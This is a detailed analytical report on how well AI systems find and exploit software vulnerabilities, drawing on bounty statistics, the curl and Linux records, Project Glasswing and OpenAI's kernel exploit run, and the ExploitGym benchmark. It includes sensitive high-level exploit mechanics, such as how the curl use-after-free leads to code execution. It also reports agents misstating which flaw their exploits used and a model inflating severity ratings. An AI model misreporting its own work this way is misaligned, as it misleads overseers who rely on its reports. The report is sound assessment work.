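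One of the three applications was an XBOW exercise with a single flag, in which the experts identified 20 vulnerabilities. In a test like de Moor's, a system gets full marks for fetching the flag even if it misses most of the other vulnerabilities. The exercise also led the systems, even those that otherwise reported little, to report many flaws that did not exist. A flag-based score would hide this too. All three applications were public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the results are still test scores. But they suggest that XBOW's 85 per cent does not estimate the share of flaws it would find in a real website.

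### Bounty programmes in 2026

Fully autonomous entrants were still rare in 2025. HackerOne credited them with just over 560 valid reports in that year's annual review, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* (2025), and XBOW alone may account for most of those. By comparison, the next edition (HackerOne, 2026) draws on 92,194 valid reports from all researchers. People who used AI were a much larger group than autonomous entrants, and 70 per cent of researchers in the 2025 survey said they did.

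The number of reports rose sharply in February 2026, when more capable models appeared. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), who runs operations at HackerOne, describes January as the end of a "human-only submission era" there. That can't be literally true, because XBOW submitted reports the year before. HackerOne received 130 per cent more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier. Reports to Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, rose 136 per cent over the first nine months (Ng, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Splunk, a software company, cautions that such figures don't prove AI caused every increase.

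In April HackerOne announced that submissions had grown 76 per cent in a year, while the share confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25 per cent. The number of confirmed reports had therefore also grown by about 76 per cent. The share of critical and high-severity flaws had risen from between 26 and 28 per cent to 32 per cent. HackerOne published these figures to advertise a new product for checking reports, but its customers have reason to notice if the figures are wrong.

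Programmes vary widely around the average. Those with public source code received especially many reports, and more duplicates, because researchers ran the same AI tools on the same code. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years together. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI triage system that rejects roughly 70 per cent of the reports it analyses, after HackerOne's own AI has filtered out others. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because most of the automated ones were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The volunteers behind the download tool curl had already ended their bounty in January, after the share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability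 reports*.

HackerOne made researchers responsible for the quality of whatever they submit, including reports drafted by a tool. During the summer it began to require proof of identity from anyone who reports to a paid programme, and it expanded its use of AI agents that close obvious spam and duplicates. Those agents now handle nearly half of all reports. In October it gave companies more control over how many reports they receive. Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* reports that HackerOne had earlier suspended payments from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source software. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, now makes researchers destroy one token of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty.

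This surge doesn't settle the prediction that AI lets unskilled people do what used to take skilled groups, because HackerOne's figures don't separate beginners from experienced researchers. The additional valid reports might come from newcomers who could find nothing before, or from professionals who now work faster.

### From web flaws to attacker levels

XBOW's record supports an OC2 reading for one technique, finding common flaws across many websites. A system that checks thousands of sites suits an opportunistic attacker, even if it fails on most of them. The record can't support OC3, because XBOW didn't have to do what an intruder would do after finding a flaw, such as steal data, move to other machines or stay hidden. The companies had also invited it to look.

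Lin and colleagues provide somewhat broader support for OC2, since ARTEMIS did a day's work to the standard of a good professional and exploited some of what it found. Seven of the nine valid findings in its best run resulted from missing or default passwords and open access, which an OC1 attacker might also exploit. That run cost $944 in language model fees, within RAND's $1,000 limit for OC1. The harness is free to download, but specialists built it, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether an amateur could use it successfully.

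The study's results can also be roughly compared with OC3, which RAND defines by a team of ten experienced professionals. The ten people in the study found 49 different valid flaws between them, while the best ARTEMIS run found nine, even with up to eight sub-agents working at once. The people worked separately for about ten hours, whereas an OC3 team would work together for months. Ten runs of ARTEMIS might have closed some of the gap, depending on how often they found the same flaws. The comparison therefore shows only that a single run with 2025 models fell well short of ten professionals.

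## How many AI-found flaws in widely used software hold up?

XBOW's system mostly tested websites, where a flaw usually affects one company. A flaw in a browser, an operating system or an encryption library can affect millions of machines. Developers have often reviewed and fuzzed such software for decades, but the first of the four predictions was that AI would still find serious unknown flaws in it. Companies now claim to have found thousands, and it is harder to work out how many are real, new and serious.

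### The first finds

Google announced in November 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, a small database program built into most phones. The developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan found a flaw in the Linux kernel with nothing but OpenAI's o3 model and a prompt, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had been reviewing the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and had already found one flaw there by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. To see whether o3 could find it too, he gave the model the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, told it to look for that type of error and ran the prompt 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported nothing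 in 66 and raised false alarms in 28. (The figures add up to 102, which he doesn't explain.)

Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but one of its other reports described a second, previously unknown use-after-free. He put the ratio of real to false reports at about 1 to 50. A skilled person had chosen the code, named the type of error and read through the output, so the discovery was far from autonomous. Still, he realised from the model's report that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

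AISLE, the company whose discoveries Simecek and colleagues used in their test, said in January 2026 that its system had found all 12 flaws fixed in that month's release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

A few months later, AI needed much less help. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a short script that had the company's coding tool, Claude Code, look for the most serious vulnerability in each file of the Linux kernel. It found a mistake from 2003 in NFS, another file-sharing system. The kernel could write a 1,056-byte reply into a 112-byte space, so an attacker on the network could overwrite the kernel's memory. Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, traced five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini had several hundred more crashes that he hadn't reported because he hadn't had time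 to check them. He used Claude Opus 4.6. Two models Anthropic had released roughly four and six months earlier found only a small fraction of the same flaws.

### Project Glasswing's scan in May 2026

Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The last column gives rates calculated from Anthropic's counts.

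| Stage | Findings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 | 27% of the candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | |
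| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a small part. The 530 reports apparently include 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked because the maintainers had asked for everything, so the reports did not all come from the 1,094 confirmed findings. For up to a third of the reports, the severity was therefore only the model's own estimate.

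If the 1,752 checked findings were a random sample, sampling error would be small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (Wilson method) would be 89.1 to 91.9 per cent for the share that are real, and 60.2 to 64.7 per cent for the share that are also high or critical severity. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4 per cent to project nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, and the second interval would give a range of about 3,730 to 4,010.

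But Anthropic doesn't claim that the sample was random or explain how it chose which findings to check first. If it started with the most convincing ones, and the 4,450 unchecked findings held up half as often as those, the total would be about 2,500. Even if none of the unchecked findings held up, the 1,094 already confirmed would be a large number of serious flaws for one model to find in a few months.

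The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that Mythos Preview rated medium or low severity, some of which will turn out to be more severe.

### The figures in November

Anthropic has kept a public vulnerability disclosure dashboard since May. The table below covers findings of every severity. The May figures, except for the number of candidates and the rate of real findings, come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

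| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share of checked findings that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the firms had checked 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them real. The share judged real rose as they checked more findings, so the later ones must have held up better than the earlier ones. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the firms had checked the best findings first, but it is not conclusive because the November list also includes findings from other Claude models.

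A bigger problem is that the 94.2 per cent covers all findings that describe a real fault. According to Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), these include faults that someone had already reported, and faults that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for instance, no attacker could normally reach the code. The share that are real, new and worth fixing must be lower, and Anthropic doesn't publish it. The company calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

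In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the project since April, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That leaves 5,276 entries, or 72 per cent. When he reviewed the same ledger in September, only two entries were marked as duplicates (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

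### Why so few patches?

The security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it.

The ledger addresses part of this complaint. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a string of characters calculated from the report's full text. Once the report is public, anyone can recalculate the hash, and it won't match if Anthropic has changed the text. Entries also stay in the ledger when Anthropic withdraws a finding. The company therefore can't quietly improve a report or drop an embarrassing one. But a hash doesn't show that a finding is right, and four-fifths of the candidates are not in the ledger.

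In May Anthropic gave its own reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had yet to run. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much. All 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were more than five months old on 2 November, and even if every one of the 629 known patches had been for those flaws, only 39 per cent of them would have been fixed. (The true share could be somewhat higher, since some of the 1,596 were probably duplicates.)

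The dashboard counts 629 patches, while the ledger marks 217 entries as fixed. The counts may differ because Anthropic reveals the details of an entry only when its disclosure period ends. Garrity goes beyond the evidence when he writes that only 217 findings have been fixed, a figure Poireault (2026) repeated in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity's own search of public records found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026.

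Only two of the 442 flaws are known to have helped an attacker. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a low rate of exploitation would be expected even if the flaws were serious, because private reporting is meant to let maintainers fix flaws before attackers learn of them.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that too few people are available to check the findings. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic has since offered maintainers OSS Scanner, a service that sends them scan results to check themselves.

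### Did the model exaggerate the severity?

Mythos Preview had rated all 1,587 of the real findings in May at least "high" in severity, but the reviewers rated 493 of them, almost a third, lower than that.

On the dashboard, Claude's severity ratings match the firms' for 88 per cent of 1,868 findings, but this doesn't show how well Claude rates severity in general. The comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so findings that the firms had downgraded were less likely to be included. The November comparison has only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and the firms rated medium or low, although the reviewers had downgraded 493 by May. Most of those 493 must be missing from it.

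Even among the included findings, the firms lowered 169 severity ratings and raised 56. Claude rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them.

Anthropic also checked 97 critical and high-severity findings from 48 projects in October. One was a false alarm and 85 met its standard for reporting, according to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*, a Russian news report. By that count, only about one in eight fell short of the standard, but Anthropic was checking its own results.

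### Firefox and other software checked by its makers

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In one way this is better evidence than the open-source scan, because the people who know the code best accepted the findings and changed the code.

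The 271 fixes are weaker evidence about severity, because Anthropic doesn't state how serious the flaws were. Counting security advisories wouldn't show this either. Mozilla normally gives a flaw found by an outsider its own CVE number but groups many memory errors found in-house under a single one, so 271 fixes could produce a much shorter list of advisories. The 271 are best read as security-related fixes for flaws, an unknown share of which would have been useful to an attacker.

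There is better evidence for one other Firefox flaw, which OpenAI researchers found with GPT-5.5 during safety tests. Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers win money by demonstrating new exploits. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that the fix prompted five of the six teams entered against Firefox to withdraw. If that is right, the flaw was certainly serious, and several professional teams had found it without OpenAI's help and were relying on it.

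The same announcement lists five exploitable flaws in Chrome, more than ten in Safari, 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD and a series of exploits for Linux. But OpenAI admits that its models produce "a high volume of false positives", so engineers from Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They also remove duplicates and correct severity ratings. OpenAI's results are hard to compare with Anthropic's 94.2 per cent because OpenAI gives no rate and the two companies may start counting at different points.

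The largest totals are the hardest to check. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own software between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and each company counted flaws by its own rules in code that outsiders mostly can't see. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, told Anthropic that 400 of its 2,000 bugs were of high or critical severity. If other partners' results are similar, most of the 129,000 are below high severity.

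### What the Linux maintainers see

Evidence from open-source maintainers deserves particular weight because they have no product to promote here and have to deal with whatever the AI systems find.

Two years ago the Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week, and by March 2026 it received five to ten a day. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said most were valid (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*). The main problem was duplicates, because researchers could not see one another's reports. In May Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

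He concluded that flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", so the project now wants researchers to report them in public. If several strangers using the same tools find a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker with those tools could find it too. The duplicates also confirm that the discoveries are repeatable, although they make each one less of an achievement for whoever reports it.

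A slide by the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, described in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026), shows that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to more than 1,500 with Linux 7.2. The rise is probably due more to AI tools than to worse code. But the rise is a poor measure of serious flaws, because the kernel project gives a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security.

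Many of the new findings concern obscure drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. In April a developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of old networking code because AI and fuzzing tools kept finding defects in drivers that hardly anyone used. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of 648 patches in one development cycle, or roughly 220 to 320, were low-priority changes driven by AI. Somebody had to read all of them, and Kicinski wrote that "we are completely overwhelmed."

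Kicinski's complaint and Tarreau's praise are compatible, because Tarreau was describing reports that people had thought worth sending to a security list, while Kicinski was describing patches of every kind. Kroah-Hartman's practice fits with both. He finds kernel bugs with an AI-assisted fuzzer that he runs on his own computer, and he writes the fixes himself. But he has barred AI-written patches from one part of the kernel unless they fix a genuine security problem.

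### What happened at curl

The most detailed independent record comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project and publishes his verdicts on the reports it receives. His experience with AI has changed more than once. The security company ZeroPath (2025) reported that its AI scanner had found 170 valid bugs in curl, and Stenberg praised the quality of the findings. During the same period, curl was receiving a growing number of bad reports from other people, and he ended its bug bounty in January 2026. The project had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the bounty since April 2019, according to his blog category *cURL and libcurl*.

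By mid-November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had confirmed in almost seven years. In a post collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring. The maintainers have received hundreds of reports in the last few months, all of which involved AI in some way.

The results of individual scans vary enormously.

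| Batch of reports | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Wrong or not a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's first scan, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 24 (83%) | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 | 4 |

The figures for the first scan come from ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL* (2026), which relays a German news report. The AISLE figures come from an AISLE press release (2026) that counts 28 valid findings, 24 of which received CVE numbers. The OSS Scanner figures come from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

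One AI scan that finds almost nothing is weak evidence that a program is secure, even if a leading model did the scanning. Mythos Preview's single find in curl in May could have meant that the model was weak or that curl had few flaws left. Many people concluded the latter, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, credited decades of careful engineering. But his post about the scan led other researchers to look for flaws, and the next release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, according to an earlier announcement by AISLE (2026). The 24 from August were in addition to those 18.

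AISLE's higher rate doesn't prove it has a better model. Stenberg attributes the quality of its reports partly to "a team of skilled humans", who presumably removed many weak findings before he saw them. By November, curl had also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some reports it rejected then might have passed in August.

The November batch helps to explain how Anthropic and its critics can both be right. Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 reports (91 per cent) described real problems, which is close to the rates on Anthropic's dashboard. But they accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The other 36 were ordinary bugs, many in combinations of options that no user is likely to try. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high-quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

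Critics who quote curl's 11 per cent against the 94.2 per cent are therefore comparing different things. They also leave out that Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and one as medium. The batch is good evidence about the value of a long list of minor findings, but provides little evidence about findings rated high or critical.

### A serious flaw in curl

Luna Tong of Anthropic had already reported a much more important flaw in curl on 15 September, which she found with OSS Scanner. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. They rated its severity high, a rating that curl had given only twice since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

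In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) explains how an attack would work. A user's program starts uploading data to a malicious server, which pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. Curl frees the memory it used for the transfer but keeps a reference to it. While curl is closing the connection, data from the server can end up in that memory, and curl may then treat part of the data as the address of code to run. This could let the attacker run their own code on the user's machine.

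For the attack to work, the upload must be roughly the right size and the memory must be arranged in a particular way, which differs between versions of Linux and between programs that use curl. Stenberg thinks most attempts would only crash the program, so the maintainers rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical". Still, the maintainers are independent and judge severity strictly, and this was one of the worst flaws found in curl for a long time.

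Dealing with such flaws exhausted the maintainers, and in July they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that other people can help. He acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before a fix is released.

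Curl's record also helps answer whether AI can find flaws that fuzzers miss, a question left open by DARPA's contest, where an ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the planted flaws. Fuzzers are best at detecting memory errors, because those tend to crash the program. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities in curl. Most of the 81 were therefore other kinds of mistakes, which a person or system had to recognise by understanding what curl was supposed to do.

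### Does the first prediction hold?

As predicted, AI systems have found serious, previously unreported flaws in software that experts had examined for years, and the maintainers have confirmed some of them. Besides the flaws in curl and NFS, Anthropic's public list includes one in FreeBSD that let an attacker run code over the network without logging in. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine.

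Critics are right that the headline totals are misleading about how many real flaws AI has found. Most of the 37,966 candidates remain unchecked, and the confirmed ones include duplicates and faults that no one will bother to fix. Reviews by the firms and by curl also document inflated severity ratings. These objections apply to the average finding, but the list still includes some serious flaws, and an attacker may need only one of them.

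The objection about obscure code applies to many of the Linux drivers and to curl's strange combinations of options, but not to the serious curl flaw, because curl tries to use the affected protocol, HTTP/2, by default whenever it connects to a secure web address.

The memory errors that Carlini found in Linux are good evidence that AI can extend what a capable professional can do, but much weaker evidence about amateur attackers. Carlini, an experienced security researcher, said of these errors, "I have never found one of these in my life before." His script was only a few lines long and almost anyone could run it, but he still had hundreds of crashes that he couldn't vouch for.

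Checking AI-found flaws may become less of an obstacle. Stenberg notes that AI reports now often come with a good proof of concept, which used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's work. An amateur who receives one can see that the program crashes, but would still have to turn the crash into control of the machine.

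## Can AI turn real flaws into working exploits?

Stenberg expected most attempts to exploit curl's serious flaw to only crash the program, as happens with many memory errors. A crash shows that a program has accessed memory it shouldn't have. To take control, an attacker has to choose what ends up in that memory and get the program to act on it, and the makers of operating systems and browsers have spent decades making that difficult.

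### Why an exploit is harder than a crash

Modern systems randomise where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what he is overwriting. They place secret values beside important data and stop the program if one changes. They also run risky components in a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over a component.

A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read or change a piece of memory. Neither is much use alone when all the defences are on, according to Anthropic's technical report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The attacker may need one flaw to learn where things are in memory and another to change the record of their account's permissions. If any step fails, the machine may crash and alert its owner.

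Some flaws never become exploits. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets a stranger crash a machine over the network but not take control of it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit. The model could not produce a working exploit for a third flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate.

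### Mythos Preview and its predecessors

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5). Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 (complete control) on ten fully patched programs. Even for Mythos Preview, only about one crash in 60 led to complete control.

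A second comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive websites. Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway to control another 29 times. These figures count successful attempts, not how many different flaws the model could exploit. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which is the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, so an attacker would still have had to get through the rest of the browser.

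Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, and the model picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to write exploits for these 40 succeeded without further help. This ability would help attackers who rely on known flaws (n-days), although the two exploits Anthropic chose to publish need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant.

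### Which exploits have outsiders confirmed?

The best-supported case is the FreeBSD flaw on Anthropic's public list. Carlini and colleagues report that, with no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview spent several hours scanning hundreds of files, found the 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of the server. An independent security company had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, which is outside evidence that the flaw is exploitable. The claim that Mythos Preview needed no guidance still depends on Anthropic's account.

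This was also an unusually easy target, because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack didn't apply. FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel, and the compiler had not placed a secret value beside the affected memory. Anthropic had not switched off any defences.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how an outside researcher used a language model, fuzzing and some manual steering to reproduce an OpenBSD kernel crash, apparently the one Anthropic reported. His work supports the finding but provides no evidence about working exploits, because the result was again a crash.

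Outsiders couldn't check most of the more impressive claims in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had exploited flaws in every major browser, and that in nearly a dozen cases it had combined two to four flaws to take over Linux. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published only hashes of some reports and exploits, which outsiders can't use to test whether an exploit works.

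Anthropic's staff did some of the work on the browser exploits. The model found the flaws and combined them into a first exploit by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the exploit more harmful. One of the resulting attacks lets the attacker write to the operating system's kernel after someone visits a web page.

Carlini and colleagues mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. They don't report how many such requests failed. Engineers at an AI company also don't represent amateurs well, even without such training.

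### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a much larger set of exploits. All are local privilege escalations, which give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it, known on Linux as root access.

The company's cyber team ran the search in mid-October on the latest Linux kernel. The target machines ran an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

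| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| AI agents select security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| A second group of agents looks for flaws in that code | 2,308 candidates within 12 hours |
| Other agents try to trigger each flaw in a virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced (74.7%) in 30 hours |
| Further agents try to exploit the most promising ones | 1,169 root exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaked information |
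| OpenAI groups exploits that use the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws that give root |

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so 7 per cent is roughly 2.8 million lines. OpenAI's agents chose those lines themselves, whereas Heelan had selected about 12,000 for o3 by hand. The model also wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. But OpenAI's specialists built the pipeline and reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers. The project took ten days, including their analysis.

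The 74.7 per cent figure may understate how many candidates were real. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, only 3 per cent of the remaining findings resulted from the model's mistaken analysis. The article doesn't explain why the agents failed to reproduce the others.

An exploit either gives root or it doesn't, so success is easier to check than a severity rating. But agents can still misreport how they gained root. In an earlier run, they claimed 200 root exploits, and reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned. An attacker would have root either way, but the difference matters when counting exploitable flaws, because two exploits might depend on the same flaw. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check before the October run.

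The researchers also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques they had never seen before. They showed the techniques to outside specialists in kernel exploitation, who didn't know them either. This is a small piece of independent evidence that the model did more than copy published methods, though OpenAI is keeping the techniques secret.

### What the exploits cost

The search cost $1,213,430 in API credits for the model, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, not counting the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline and checked its results. An attacker couldn't necessarily get a single exploit for $1,280, because that figure is an average over a very large search. The first two stages have to cover a lot of code before anyone knows which flaws will be useful.

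OpenAI estimated that the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. It multiplied 948 by $20,000 and by $70,000, the amounts two hacking contests have paid for a Linux exploit of this type. Those prices reflect scarcity, so nobody would pay them for all 948 exploits.

A smaller experiment allows a better comparison with people. Google's kernelCTF programme pays for exploits against a hardened version of Linux that exposes less code to attack. OpenAI reports that its pipeline produced 21 root exploits on its own adapted copy of that system in 112 hours, for $32,936. By comparison, the programme had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind from all participants in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them.

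OpenAI hasn't publicly named the model behind these results, calling it an upcoming cyber model. TechRadar said the report read like guerrilla marketing. OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved security professionals, which had developed 24 local escalation exploits. The increase from 24 to 948 can't be attributed to the model alone unless both models had the same pipeline and budget, and neither TechRadar nor Help Net Security reports that they did.

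### How many of the 948 flaws were new?

By the end of the ten days, the kernel's developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had fixes waiting to enter the main code, and 299 were being publicly reported or discussed.

Neither news account explains whether the 299 include the patched and staged flaws. If they include all of them, 299 of the 948 flaws (32 per cent) were publicly known. If the three groups are separate, 403 (43 per cent) were.

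It is also unclear who had reported the known flaws. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports by the time it published, starting with the most serious flaws, and some of the patches and discussions may have resulted from those reports. If so, more than 649 flaws could have been new when OpenAI found them, although TechRadar treats the known ones as not brand new. Other people may also have already known about some of the flaws that weren't public, and either reported them privately or kept them for their own use.

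Other people probably found some of the same flaws as OpenAI, given how many duplicate reports the kernel's security list receives. OpenAI also thanked the wider security community for contributing its own findings. But even if others found a third or more of OpenAI's flaws, that would not prove they could exploit them.

Neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar quotes a kernel maintainer about the run. The maintainers' clearest response is the patches. These confirm that at least those flaws deserved fixing, but not that the exploits work, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without testing whether it gives root access.

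The objection about obscure drivers applies less here than to most long lists of AI findings, because OpenAI's agents looked only at code that ordinary users can reach, and each exploit worked on a standard desktop system.

### What ExploitGym measured

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) had already tested the same skill, using 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write a working exploit. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag, a secret string that can be read only with unauthorized access. A second AI system then checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw, which rules out the kind of substitution that OpenAI's reviewers found in 20 of their 200 cases.

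University researchers designed the test, while staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments. The results below come from runs with standard defences and the models' own safeguards switched off.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) |
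| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |

Wang and colleagues also found a large jump between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but a smaller one than Anthropic reported. They found that Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, while in Anthropic's Firefox experiment it had 90 times as many successes. The Firefox ratio is unstable because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice.

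The models scored much lower with the defences turned back on, though they still succeeded in some cases. Mythos Preview might also have solved more with longer runs, since its failed attempts lasted an average of 112 minutes (calculated from the published averages), close to the two-hour maximum.

Reported scores for the same model also differ. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.4 per cent on ExploitGym, while OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The company does not explain the difference, but 25.95 per cent equals 233 of 898 flaws, which suggests that OpenAI used the full set with more time or a different harness.

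### Skill or memory?

The flaws in ExploitGym are public, as are solutions to some of them, so a model might reproduce a memorized exploit instead of working one out. The October 2026 study *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested AI systems in five environments, using flaws that had no published solution. Some of these flaws were still unpatched during the test.

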